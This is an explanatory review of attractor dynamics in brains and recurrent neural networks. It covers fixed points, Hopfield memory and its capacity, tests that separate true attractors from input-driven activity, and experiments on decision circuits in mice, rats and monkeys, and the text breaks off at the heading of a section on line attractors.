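# Attractor dynamics in brains and in trained artificial networks

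## What an attractor is and how a circuit is tested for one

An attractor is a set of states that a system's own dynamics carry it towards and then keep it near. For example, a ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. In a network of neurons, each state is a pattern of activity across the whole network. Attractors interest neuroscientists because such a pattern can outlast the stimulus that produced it. Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain*, list working memory, perception, decision-making, planning and spatial navigation among the functions that attractors may support. Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, call the theory and its confirmation one of the biggest success stories in systems neuroscience. They add that artificial networks trained on memory, integration and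 decision tasks also develop attractors. Both claims depend on distinguishing attractors from activity that only looks like them, which is difficult.

### Firing rates, states and flow

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Most attractor models ignore the individual spikes and treat each neuron, or each group of similar neurons, as a unit with a firing rate, the number of spikes it emits per second. This leaves out a lot, including ion channels, transmitter levels and the exact timing of spikes, but it is a fair description if the rates at one moment are enough to predict the rates at the next.

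A network of N units then has N rates at any moment, and those N numbers fix a single point in a space with one axis per unit, the state space. As the rates change, the point moves. The flow is the rule that gives the direction and speed of that movement at every point. The usual choice of rule is the rate equation:

τ dr/dt = −r + φ(Wr + I)

Here r is the list of firing rates and dr/dt is how fast they are changing. The matrix W holds the connection strengths. Its entry in row i and column j is the effect of unit j on unit i, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. Wr is the input the units receive from one another, and I is the input from outside the network. The function φ turns each unit's total input into a rate. It is usually S-shaped, because a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative or arbitrarily high. The term −r is a leak, which pulls every rate towards zero unless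 input sustains it, and the time constant τ sets how quickly the rates change. With no connections and no input, the rates shrink in proportion to e^(−t/τ). W is treated as constant because learning changes it much more slowly than activity changes.

(Some authors track each unit's summed input, h = Wr + I, in place of its rate. For a constant I the equation becomes τ dh/dt = −h + Wφ(h) + I, and nothing below depends on which form one uses.)

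A fixed point is a state where the right-hand side of the network's equation is zero, so the network stays there. It is stable if nearby states flow back to it, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end up there. A stable fixed point is the simplest attractor. Khona and Fiete define an attractor more generally as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The set must be minimal because nearby states also flow into a ball of states around a stable fixed point, but only the point itself is the attractor.

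Miller (2016) points out in *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* that no living circuit is literally at a fixed point, because membrane voltages are always changing. A fixed point describes averages, such as the mean firing rate of a large group of cells. Noise also keeps disturbing the activity, so in practice an attractor is a state that it moves toward and stays near for a while.

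### How positive feedback holds a memory

A single neuron adds up its inputs over roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, while Khona and Fiete estimate that integrating circuits do so over about 1 to 100 seconds. To integrate for that long, a circuit has to cancel the leak in its neurons. It generally does this through positive feedback, in which active units excite one another or inhibit whatever inhibits them.

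One unit is enough to see it work. Let the unit excite itself with weight 2, measure time in units of τ, take φ to be tanh (an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1), and leave out the input:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x)

The rate x is measured relative to some middle level, so it can be negative. Fixed points occur where feedback balances leak, that is, where x = tanh(2x). The solutions are 0, about +0.96 and about −0.96.

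A fixed point is stable if the slope of the right-hand side is negative there. The slope is −1 + 2(1 − tanh²(2x)), which simplifies to 1 − 2x² at a fixed point because tanh(2x) = x there. At zero the slope is +1. A small upward displacement makes dx/dt positive, which increases the displacement, so zero is unstable. At ±0.96 the slope is about −0.83, so a small displacement causes a change in the opposite direction and dies out within a few time constants. Every positive starting value therefore ends at +0.96 and every negative one at −0.96, with zero as the border between the two basins.

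If an input is put back inside the tanh and the unit starts at −0.96, an input of 0.4 raises the state only to about −0.87, and the state falls back when the input stops. An input of 1 removes the negative resting state altogether, as does any input above about 0.53. The state then rises past zero towards +1, and when the input ends it settles at +0.96. The unit now holds a record of the last strong input it received. Without noise it would hold that record indefinitely, even though its leak alone would erase any activity within a few τ.

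With a self-connection of 0.5, the memory disappears. The slope at zero is w − 1 for a self-connection of strength w, so here it is −0.5 and zero is stable. There are no other fixed points, so the effect of any pulse fades. *Fixed Point Attractor Theory Bridges Structure and Function in C. elegans*, a modelling paper on a small worm's nervous system, describes the same change in a one-neuron circuit, where strengthening the self-connection increases the number of fixed points from one to three, with the middle one unstable.

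Miller describes two circuits of two units each. In the first, unit 1 excites unit 2, and unit 2 inhibits unit 1. A pulse of current moves the pair to a new steady state, but they return to the original one when the pulse ends. In the second, each unit strongly excites itself. This circuit has three stable states: both units silent, or either one firing at 100 spikes per second while the other is silent. If only one unit is active, its rate falls to zero from below 50 spikes per second and climbs to 100 from above 50, so a pulse that pushes it past 50 leaves it firing after the pulse ends.

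The active state's rate of 100 spikes per second is a problem because recorded rates in memory tasks often change by no more than 10 spikes per second, as Miller notes. Feedback strong enough to sustain activity tends to increase it until φ flattens out (the worked example settles at 96 per cent of its maximum). Slow synaptic receptors can lower the active rate to 20 or 30 spikes per second, and strong inhibition of the excited group can in principle lower it further. Even so, the simplest model, a saturated switch, is probably wrong for cortex.

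With many units, the slope becomes a matrix, and a fixed point is stable when all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts. A small displacement in any direction then eventually shrinks.

### Autonomous and input-driven dynamics

In the worked example, the memory is what the unit does after the input ends. Dynamics are autonomous when the network itself produces the change, with no time-varying or state-specific input. Brain circuits never fully meet this condition, because other circuits and the senses constantly send them input. Khona and Fiete therefore use a looser criterion, "effectively autonomous" dynamics, which allows steady inputs that favour none of the candidate attractor states. In a compass circuit, this allows uniform background excitation but excludes a visible landmark, which drives the cells for one particular heading.

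A steady input can change which attractors a network has. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026) analyses large networks of N units whose connection strengths are random, with variance g²/N. Without input, activity dies away when the gain g is below 1 and is chaotic when g is above 1. At g = 3, a constant input that differs randomly from unit to unit weakens the chaos, and an input strength of about 4.15 eliminates it, leaving a fixed pattern of activity. An experimenter who changes a circuit's background conditions may therefore change the attractors under study.

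### Kinds of attractor

A discrete attractor is one of several separate stable states, like the two in the worked example. Hopfield networks store memories this way. A line attractor is a continuous line of stable states, so a network can hold any value of a graded quantity such as eye position. A ring attractor is a similar line whose ends join, which makes it suitable for representing an angle. A torus attractor is a doughnut-shaped surface of stable states, each specified by two angles. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the network's state travels around repeatedly, as the rhythms of walking and breathing seem to require. A chaotic attractor is a bounded region in which the state never settles or repeats, and small differences between starting states grow.

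Lines, rings and tori are continuous attractors. A push along one of them neither grows nor shrinks, because the matrix has an eigenvalue of zero in that direction. Small errors in the weights generally upset this balance. Lines, rings and tori are also manifolds, a general term for smooth surfaces in state space. A manifold need not be an attractor, which causes much of the confusion in this field. Any smooth surface that the activity traces out is a manifold, whatever keeps the activity there.

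### Four tests

Khona and Fiete set out four predictions for a circuit with attractor dynamics, the last of which applies only to circuits that add up a signal over time.

- **Localization.** The circuit's states lie on or near a small, low-dimensional set.
- **Return.** After a push off that set, the state flows quickly back to it.
- **Invariance.** The same set of states, and the same relations between cells, persist over time, across surroundings, in waking and sleep, and after the removal of any input that singles out particular states.
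- **Isometry.** Equal changes in the variable correspond to equal lengths along the attractor. In a compass circuit, a 10-degree turn should move the state equally far whichever way the animal faces to begin with.

The most direct way to check for localization is to record many cells at once and map the cloud of observed states, using methods that reduce it to two or three dimensions or detect holes and loops in it. Invariance can be tested with far fewer cells, because an attractor fixes which cells fire together. Suppose two compass cells prefer headings 40 degrees apart. In the dark, both preferences may rotate by 90 degrees relative to the room, but if a ring attractor generates the activity, they should stay 40 degrees apart. Recordings of pairs of cells gave such evidence well before anyone could map a whole population.

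If random noise hits N cells independently, only about K/N of its variance lies along an attractor of dimension K, and the rest should disappear as activity returns to the attractor. In a circuit of 1,000 cells with a ring attractor, which has dimension 1, about 99.9 per cent of the variance should vanish and the remaining 0.1 per cent should stay as a small error in the stored angle. A continuous attractor thus corrects nearly all noise, but not the part that changes the stored value, and these small errors accumulate into a slow drift.

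Anatomy can support the claim that a circuit has an attractor, but can't settle it. Neurons arranged in a physical ring are suggestive, but moving them around while keeping every connection would not change the dynamics.

Khona and Fiete treat invariance as the defining prediction of the four and call low-dimensional structure necessary but not sufficient. Their example is the place cells of the hippocampus, which fire at particular locations. In any one environment, the population's activity lies on a low-dimensional manifold, but the correlations between cells do not carry over to other environments.

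### Low-dimensional activity without an attractor

Activity can be low-dimensional simply because the input is. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, prove a general version of this. Start a network from a fixed state and give it an input from a family that m numbers describe. The state at any moment depends only on those m numbers and on how much time has passed, so the states it visits fill at most m + 1 dimensions, whatever the weights and however many units there are. They put m at 2 for the working-memory and decision tasks they list. An experimenter who trains an animal or a network on such a task and then finds a surface of three dimensions or fewer has, so far, learned mostly about the task. (For navigation, where the input can be any path at all, m is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.)

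Short recordings have a similar effect. Activity in cortex typically stays correlated with itself for about 100 milliseconds, and a reaching movement lasts about a second, so a recording of one reach contains around ten independent samples. Ten samples cannot span many dimensions, even if the electrodes record hundreds of cells. When Zhao and colleagues account for this, their randomly connected networks match the dimensionality that others had measured in primate motor cortex. They caution that the match may itself be a product of the short recording, so it is weak evidence that motor cortex is randomly wired. It does mean that the wiring cannot be inferred from a low dimension count.

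A ring seems like better evidence than a dimension count, because it is such a specific shape. It is not much better if something circular is driving the network. Take two units with no connections at all, one receiving the cosine of an angle θ and the other its sine:

τ dx/dt = −x + cos θ

τ dy/dt = −y + sin θ

If θ turns at a constant angular speed ω, the pair of rates soon traces a circle of radius 1/√(1 + ω²τ²), lagging behind the input by an angle of arctan(ωτ). The activity also passes a naive version of the return test, because if it is pushed off the circle, the error shrinks as e^(−t/τ). But the circle comes entirely from the input. Five time constants after the input is switched off, less than 1 per cent of the activity remains.

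O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella (2026), in *Embedding of Low‑Dimensional Sensory Dynamics in Recurrent Networks*, show that recurrent networks can behave in the same way. Their theorems concern contracting networks, meaning that if two copies start in different states and receive the same input, each step multiplies the distance between them by at most a fixed factor ρ below 1. The network's state therefore depends mostly on recent input (about the last 20 steps at ρ = 0.95), and the effect of its starting state dies out. When a steadily rotating signal drives such a network, its state comes to depend only on the signal's current angle. For almost any choice of network and signal, the state varies smoothly with the angle and is different for each angle, as long as the network has more than 2d units, where d is the dimension of what drives it. Three units therefore suffice for a ring (d = 1)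 and five for a torus (d = 2).

They also trained a network of eight units to predict the next value of a signal resembling head direction. The network's activity formed a clean ring, with 99.8 per cent of the variance in three dimensions, and a topological analysis of the states found a single dominant loop. This would be an excellent result by the standards of many papers on neural manifolds.

A strictly contracting network cannot have a ring attractor, because under constant input it has exactly one fixed point. Contraction brings any two states closer together at every step, whereas two fixed points would stay the same distance apart. A rotating input can drive the network's states around a ring, but once that input stops, they all converge to a single point.

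This argument is somewhat weaker for trained networks, because in most of them the weights grew past the simple bound that guarantees contraction. The largest factor by which the weights could stretch a difference between states ended between 1.02 and 1.48, and the guarantee requires a value below 1. Networks started from five random states still converged when they received the same input, so the effect of the starting state disappeared while the signal ran. However, no experiment switched the signal off, and the theorems do not cover networks with several stable states. The theory therefore establishes the confound for contracting networks and makes it plausible for the trained ones.

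O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella offer the result as a mechanism for the rings that others have found in the head-direction systems of flies and mice. This explains the ring in an animal that is awake and turning its head, but not why the ring in rodents persists in sleep, as Khona and Fiete report that it does.

### Removing the input and pushing the activity

The two accounts part company once the experimenter intervenes, but only with the right intervention:

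| What the experimenter does | Ring attractor | Contracting network with a circular input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the circular input on | Activity forms a ring | Activity forms a ring |
| Pushes activity off the ring, input on | It returns | It returns |
| Replaces the input with a constant, uniform one | Activity stays where it was on the ring, apart from slow drift | Activity falls to a single state |
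| Then pushes activity along the ring | It stays at the new position | There is no ring left to push along |

Pushing a circuit's activity while its input is still on proves little, because the input itself can restore the activity. Pushing the activity along the ring while a landmark is in view also proves little, because the landmark would pull it back even in a true ring attractor. Khona and Fiete therefore recommend testing in effectively autonomous conditions, even for circuits that respond to input most of the time.

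How fast a circuit responds is another clue, and one that is easier to obtain. Attractors resist change, so moving the state takes a strong input and some time. Khona and Fiete count this against an attractor account of orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex, where cells respond to edges at particular angles. They reason that perception has to follow a changing scene quickly, and that direct drive from the eyes would do this better than an attractor would. They want measurements of response speed before deciding.

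Fitting a model to recordings may not reveal a circuit's recurrent connections reliably enough to replace interventions. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose true wiring is known, in which one population of cells depends on structured input from another. A model fitted to the activity without constraints largely missed that input and gave the receiving population spurious connections to itself, so it relied on memory in place of sensory input. A second model, which was given the connections that exist between the two populations but not their strengths, recovered their signs and rough sizes. When both models were pushed into a saturated state and left to relax, the unconstrained model oscillated and decayed at the wrong rates, while the constrained one closely followed the true circuit.

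The same problem arises in human recordings. *Intrinsic dynamic shapes responses to external stimulation in the human brain* fitted models to signals from electrodes inside the brain and found that leaving out the stimulus produced spurious recurrent connections. Some recurrence remained when the stimulus was included, and the paper attributes much of the brain's response to its own internal dynamics. Omitting the stimulus therefore exaggerates recurrence, which biases the analysis towards finding attractors. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, models in which context alters the inputs and models in which it alters the recurrent dynamics both explain the same recordings, so the data cannot show which is right. The paper suggests perturbing the activity or the inputs to tell them apart, because the two kinds of model would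 respond differently.

### Which circuit generates the dynamics

A region that passes every test might still be copying an attractor in another circuit. A region that only reads out a ring attractor will show the same ring, in the dark and in sleep, and will return to it after a push because input from the upstream circuit drives it back.

To test whether a region is only downstream of the circuit that generates the attractor, an experimenter has to push the region's state along the attractor. If the region is only downstream, its state should jump back when the push ends, because the push did not change the state of the source circuit. The shift should persist if the region generates the attractor or lies upstream of the circuit that does. This test requires knowing the attractor's shape well enough to aim the push along it.

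During practised reaching movements, activity in motor cortex follows stable, low-dimensional paths. Khona and Fiete cite perturbation experiments suggesting that input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, drives these paths, although several theories explain them as limit cycles or other attractors within the cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports compatible results from modelling. In its networks without recurrent connections, feedback from the senses and about the task's goal generated all of the dynamics. In its recurrent networks, the recurrent weights were slightly larger than the sensory weights, but the recurrent currents were only about half as large as the sensory currents, so comparing the weights alone would have wrongly suggested that recurrent input was stronger.

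Khona and Fiete think it is worth knowing whether the brain solves a problem with attractors even before anyone can say where those attractors are. For example, people looking at a Necker cube, a line drawing that can be seen in depth in two ways, report that it flips between the two, which is what a system with two attractors and some noise would produce. As of their 2022 review, nobody had identified a local circuit responsible for the flipping, and there may not be one, because the two states may be spread across many brain areas.

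## Discrete attractors for stored patterns and choices

A circuit with two stable states can remember one of two things. To remember many things, a network needs many stable states and a way of choosing which patterns of activity they are. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gave a simple rule for choosing them, and a network that follows it can recover a whole memory from part of one. Hopfield's example was a reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. An ideal memory would find the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", even with the name misspelt.

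### The Hopfield network

Each of the N units is either firing, written +1, or silent, written −1. A memory is a pattern ξ of N such values. To store n patterns, one sets the connection between units i and j to

W_ij = ξ_i(1)ξ_j(1) + ξ_i(2)ξ_j(2) + … + ξ_i(n)ξ_j(n)

and leaves out self-connections, so W_ii = 0. Each pattern adds 1 to the connection if the two units are in the same state in that pattern, and subtracts 1 if they are in opposite states. Neuroscientists call this kind of rule Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, because a connection changes according to the joint activity of the two cells it links. A synapse could follow such a rule without any information about the rest of the network.

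Recall starts by setting the units to a cue, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. The units then update one at a time, in random order. Unit i computes its total input h_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j, where x_j is the current state of unit j, and becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Hopfield chose random order because there is no evidence that the brain synchronizes all its neurons.

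To show that this process must come to rest, he assigned every state of the network an energy:

E = −½ Σ_(i≠j) W_ij x_i x_j

The energy is low when units with a positive connection agree and units with a negative connection disagree. The state of unit i appears in the sum twice for each partner j, once with W_ij and once with W_ji. If the weights are symmetric (W_ij = W_ji), these two terms are equal, and summed over all partners they contribute −x_i h_i to the energy. A unit flips only if its state and its input have opposite signs, so a flip changes that contribution from +|h_i| to −|h_i|, and E falls by 2|h_i|. The network has a finite number of states, so E cannot keep falling, and the updates must end at a stable fixed point, where no unit flips.

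The Hebbian rule makes the weights symmetric, but real synapses need not be. Without symmetry, a flip can raise the energy and the proof fails, but the network may still work. Hopfield simulated 30 units with random, asymmetric weights and found that they usually settled into a stable state. Starting the same network from 50 different states led to only two or three end states. Occasionally a network alternated between states or wandered chaotically within a small region.

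### Recalling a pattern of eight units

Take one stored pattern and a cue in which units 1 and 3 are wrong:

| Unit | Stored pattern | Cue | Input to the unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +5 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −5 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 7 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Each other unit adds 1 to the input favouring unit i's stored value if it is correct, and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. Unit 1, which is wrong, receives input from six correct units and one wrong one, which gives 6 − 1 = 5 in favour of its stored value. Unit 2, which is correct, receives input from five correct units and two wrong ones, which gives 3. All eight inputs therefore have the sign of the stored pattern, so the six correct units stay as they are and the two wrong ones flip back when they are updated. The energy falls from −4 to −14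 at the first correction and to −28 at the second.

The network would also correct three errors. With five or more, it settles into the pattern's mirror image, which has every sign reversed and is also a stable state. With four, each unit's input opposes its current state, so the first unit to update flips, and that flip determines which of the two stable states the network reaches. The border between their basins is thus halfway between the pattern and its mirror image.

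### How many patterns fit

When a network of N units stores n patterns, the pattern being recalled contributes N − 1 to a unit's input in the right direction. The other patterns contribute (n − 1)(N − 1) terms of random sign, whose sum averages zero but has a standard deviation of √((n − 1)(N − 1)). The signal is therefore about √(N/n) times the noise, so the number of patterns per unit limits recall.

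Hopfield tested this with a network of 100 units. When it stored five random patterns, they were almost always stable. When it stored 15, about half shifted to a stable state with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest changed into quite different states. He put the storage limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. Later theory gives 0.138 for a large network without noise, so 1,000 units can hold about 138 patterns.

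The limit is sharp because errors cause further errors. At 0.138 patterns per unit, the signal is 2.7 times the standard deviation of the noise, and only about 4 units in 1,000 receive an input of the wrong sign at first. When those units flip, they add to the noise in every other unit's input. The damage stays small below the limit, but above it the errors multiply until the network loses the pattern. Because every pattern has the same weight in the sum, overloading the network destroys both old and new memories. Hopfield addressed this by limiting each weight to between −3 and +3, so that new patterns gradually overwrite the oldest ones.

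Unwanted stable states appear well below capacity. In Hopfield's 30-unit network with five stored patterns, about 85 per cent of random starts led to a stored pattern or its mirror image, and about 10 per cent led to stable states with no obvious meaning. Cues with up to five wrong units reached the nearest pattern more than 90 per cent of the time, but those with 12 wrong units did so only 20 per cent of the time.

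### Storing cycles and chaos

A network with symmetric weights that updates one unit at a time can store only fixed points. To store a rhythm or a sequence, one pattern has to lead to another, which requires asymmetric weights. Aguilera and De Martino (2026), in *Storing Infinite Dynamical Attractors in Nonreciprocal Associative Neural Networks*, work out how many such memories a large network can hold. (Similar weight rules underlie one form of attention in language models.)

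In the simplest case, each memory is a pair of patterns, and the weights combine products of each pattern with itself and products of one pattern with the other. An angle φ sets the balance between these two kinds of product. At φ = 0, each pattern supports only itself, as in the Hopfield network. At larger angles, each pattern also pushes the network towards the other pattern or its mirror image, and the state can travel round a limit cycle.

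If every pair uses the same angle, the cycles interfere, and the capacity falls far below the classical value. If the angles are spread evenly, so that the cycles run at different frequencies, much of the interference cancels. A fixed point stored among such cycles has a capacity of about 0.27 patterns per unit, roughly double the classical value. Most cycles also gain capacity, but the network cannot store cycles with angles above about 0.32π. Aguilera and De Martino also stored a chaotic attractor built from four patterns, and their simulations matched the theory. They conjecture that the variety of rhythms in the hippocampus and cortex may serve to keep memories apart.

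*Beyond Fixed Points* (2026) shows that the number of limit cycles in one asymmetric design can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of units. All its units update simultaneously, an assumption Hopfield avoided as unbiological.

### Do brains store many patterns this way?

The hippocampus and the olfactory cortex are the usual candidates for storing patterns as discrete attractors. Excitatory cells in both connect widely with one another, and animals can recognise a place or a smell from part of it. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for two-state circuits, because the wiring is only suggestive and a network without feedback can also learn to turn a partial cue into a complete output. Correlations between place cells change from one environment to another, but either a store of many separate maps or different inputs in each environment would explain this.

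The best evidence for discrete attractors comes from decisions, mainly because they are easier to test than stored patterns. A direct test of stored patterns would place neural activity between two of them, see whether it moves to one, and repeat this for other pairs. A hundred patterns make 4,950 pairs, and an experimenter does not know in advance which patterns an animal has stored. A choice between left and right involves only one pair of states, and the animal's response shows which one its brain ended up in.

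### How two groups of cells settle a choice

In the standard decision circuit, one group of excitatory cells receives the evidence for going left and another receives the evidence for going right. Each group excites itself and suppresses the other through a shared pool of inhibitory cells. Theorists call this winner-take-all because the circuit ends with one group firing strongly and the other nearly silent.

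The same circuit can add up evidence before it settles. Let a be the strength of each group's self-excitation and b the strength with which it inhibits its rival. Near the state where both groups are equally active, the curve φ that turns input into firing rate is roughly a straight line with slope g. If I₁ and I₂ are the inputs to the two groups, the difference D between their rates follows

τ dD/dt = (k − 1)D + g(I₁ − I₂), where k = g(a + b)

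Inhibition appears in k with a plus sign because a group that gets ahead suppresses its rival, which then suppresses it less. If k is below 1, the lead decays. If k is exactly 1, the circuit adds up the difference between the inputs perfectly until the rates become too high or too low for the straight-line approximation. If k is 1.1 and τ is 20 milliseconds, a lead grows by a factor of 2.7 every 200 milliseconds. Over a few hundred milliseconds the circuit still integrates fairly well, though evidence that arrives 200 milliseconds earlier ends up with 2.7 times the weight. As the lead grows, the losing group falls silent and the winner approaches its maximum rate, where the curve flattens and the state settles in one of two attractors.

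The sum of the two rates instead has a growth factor of g(a − b) − 1, so it returns quickly to its resting value if inhibition is at least as strong as self-excitation. The balanced state therefore attracts activity in one direction and repels it in the other, which makes it a saddle point. The border between the two basins, called the separatrix, runs through it. Strong evidence carries the state quickly into the correct basin, while noise can carry it across the border and cause an error. *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026) analysed simulated decisions of this kind and found that, in trials with weak evidence, activity moved along the separatrix until random fluctuations pushed it to one side.

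Recordings of ordinary trials may not reveal this structure. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) compares three decision models: a single point attractor driven by inputs, a line attractor, and a system with two stable states. All three can produce the same trajectories. Perturbing the activity can distinguish them, but only if the analysis allows for the right kind of dynamics. A linear model recovered the point and line attractors from perturbation data, but representing two stable states required a nonlinear model.

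### Pushing activity in mouse motor cortex

The clearest test of this kind comes from the anterior lateral motor cortex of mice, an area at the front of the brain that helps to plan licking. In the delayed-response task, a mouse receives an instruction to lick left or right, waits, then licks after a go cue. During the delay, activity in the area moves towards one of two end points, depending on which way the mouse will lick.

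The experimenters briefly displaced this activity with optogenetics, a technique that uses light to control genetically modified neurons. The activity usually returned to the end point it had been heading for. Occasionally it went to the other one, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction. The activity did not settle anywhere in between, as expected if two basins share a border. With a line attractor, it should have stayed where the push left it. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* adds that an external input probably guides the attractor during the delay, which would explain why the activity ramps up gradually.

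A region that only copied the plan from elsewhere would also show the recoveries, so the flips are more informative. The lasting flips and the wrong licks show that this area is part of the circuit that holds the plan, or influences it, though other areas may also help hold the plan.

Activity takes a more complex path to the end points than in the two-group model. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* reports that delay activity in a network model of this area moves through about ten dimensions, whereas the classical model predicts two. The network still settled into one of two stable states when the modellers withheld the go cue. Recordings from mice provided a partial check. On some trials, the go cue came after 1.8 seconds instead of the usual 1.2. Activity along the choice direction had levelled off by 1.2 seconds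 and stayed level without the cue, as an attractor would require, but the longer delay tested this for only another 0.6 seconds.

In *Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease*, distracting stimuli disrupted the affected mice more than healthy ones. Networks trained to reproduce the affected mice's cortical activity also had choice attractors that were less robust to distractors. These attractors were found in the fitted networks, not measured in the mice, so this is only a plausible explanation of the memory problem.

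Discrete attractors also do not seem to be a permanent feature of the area. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, mice learned to withhold a lick until a delay had passed. The delay changed between blocks of trials, for example from 1 second to 3. The same area was necessary for the timing. It formed part of an integrator with the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, and their ramping activity served as an adjustable timer. The attractors an experimenter finds may therefore depend on what the animal has learned to do.

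### Choice dynamics in monkeys and rats

Two large sets of recordings published in 2025 both estimated the dynamics of a choice directly from spikes, and they support somewhat different pictures.

Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, analysed two monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares and touched a target when ready. Their model describes each decision as a single hidden number x, which rolls downhill on a landscape Φ(x) while noise jostles it:

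dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t)

Here D is the strength of the noise and ξ(t) is its random value at each moment. Each neuron has its own curve relating its firing rate to x. The landscape and the curves can take any shape, so the fit does not build in attractors.

In both monkeys, the landscape sloped down almost steadily to the correct choice and had a single barrier on the way to the wrong one. Easier checkerboards gave a steeper slope and a higher barrier. Genkin and colleagues found the same shape when they fitted the model to spikes from a simulated winner-take-all network. The model also explained why neurons with very different average responses could all take part in one decision, because they had different curves for the same x. From the activity of whole populations, it predicted the choice with a median accuracy of 89.9 per cent in one monkey and 73.2 per cent in the other. This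 was better than a decoder trained on the choices, even though the model was fitted without using them.

However, the checkerboard stayed on while the monkeys decided, so the landscape combines the effect of the stimulus with the network's own dynamics. The fits also stop when the monkey responds, so they cannot show whether the activity would have stayed in its final state.

In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave rats a task that makes it possible to separate the effects of input from the circuit's autonomous dynamics. The rats heard randomly timed clicks from the left and right for 0.2 to 1 second, then turned to the side with more clicks. Activity just after a click shows the effect of the input, and activity between clicks shows what the circuit does without it. The researchers recorded from six frontal and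 striatal regions in 12 rats.

Early in a trial, the clicks drove most of the change in the state. Each one moved it along one direction, while the autonomous dynamics were slow in both dimensions of the fitted model. Later the autonomous dynamics dominated and carried the state in a largely different direction, and further clicks had little effect. Standard attractor models predict that in the early phase evidence builds up along a line, with autonomous dynamics pulling the state back whenever it leaves the line. Luo and colleagues found no such line. A version of their model limited to the standard hypotheses fitted the recordings less well, even though it had far fewer parameters and so was less prone to overfitting.

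They propose that the rat makes up its mind at the switch between phases. A simplified model could estimate when the switch happened in 34.7 per cent of trials, and the timing varied widely. Clicks influenced the rat's choice until the switch, when their influence dropped abruptly to zero. This test is not completely independent, because the simplified model assumes that clicks stop counting at the switch and its parameters were fitted partly to choices. However, the model's assumptions could not have caused the rats to ignore late clicks.

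Both sets of recordings are consistent with two outcomes on either side of an unstable region, but they differ in how activity reaches those outcomes. Genkin and colleagues need only one dimension to describe the path, partly because they let each neuron's response to x follow any curve. In the rats, the average path also looked like a single curve with two stable ends, but individual trials spread over a surface. The species, brain areas and tasks all differ, so the two results may reflect different mechanisms.

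In a two-basin circuit, settling into one basin both ends the decision and stores the choice. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to report the end of the decision and the choice separately. One eye movement signalled that the monkey had decided, and a later one showed what it had decided. Zylberberg and Shadlen describe separate but coordinated representations in parietal cortex, which a single pair of attractors would not provide without some additional mechanism.

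### Evidence carried by sequences of cells

In all these models, a group of cells holds the evidence or the choice by staying active. In many recordings, cells instead fire briefly one after another, and which cells take part depends on the choice. In *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics*, Suzuki, Joho and colleagues (2026) found that activity in the prefrontal cortex of mice changed continuously through each choice trial, unlike a stable pattern of firing, and followed a similar course from trial to trial.

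*Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* (Brown, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a sequence could carry a running total. In the task, mice ran along a virtual corridor where towers appeared on both sides for 200 centimetres. They then ran 100 centimetres without towers and turned to the side where more towers had appeared.

In one of their models, two chains of neurons run along the corridor, one for each side. The neuron at position i in the left chain follows

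dr_(i,L)/dt = −a r_(i,L) + [b r_(i,L) + c r_(i−1,L) − e r_(i,R) + cue + P_i − T]⁺

The brackets with the plus sign set negative values to zero. The neuron leaks at rate a, excites itself with strength b, and receives inhibition of strength e from its counterpart in the right chain. The cue term is the input from towers on the left. The signal P_i lifts the neuron above its threshold T only when the mouse is at position i, so one pair of neurons is active at a time. As the mouse moves, connections of strength c pass the total to the next pair.

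At each position, this is the familiar circuit of two competing groups. The sequence therefore removes persistent firing in individual cells, but the model still needs positive feedback and precise tuning. Without that tuning, the total leaks away or grows out of control. A second model replaces each pair with a row of neurons, in which the position of a small bump of activity represents the total. A neuron in the chains should fire more as the evidence leans further to its side, whereas a neuron in the bump model should fire most at one particular total.

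Brown and colleagues looked for these differences in 14,247 neurons from 26 mice. In the anterior cingulate and retrosplenial cortex, 56 and 48 per cent of neurons were sensitive to the evidence, and most of those behaved as in the chain model. In the hippocampus, 25 per cent were sensitive to it, and most of those preferred particular totals. Later in the maze, the cortical neurons responded more like switches, distinguishing left from right more than they distinguished between totals. This is roughly what a circuit would show if it first added up the towers and then settled on a choice.

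Firing preferences cannot establish the wiring, because a variant in which the two chains do not inhibit each other can also match them. The proposed test is to excite one neuron as the mouse passes the position where that neuron normally fires. If the chains compete, later neurons in the same chain should fire more and those in the other chain less. If the chains are independent, firing in the other chain should not change. In the bump model, strong enough excitation should move the bump, changing the firing of only the neurons tuned to the old and new totals. Brown and colleagues have simulated these experiments but have not yet performed them in mice.

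## Line attractors for holding and adding up a graded quantity

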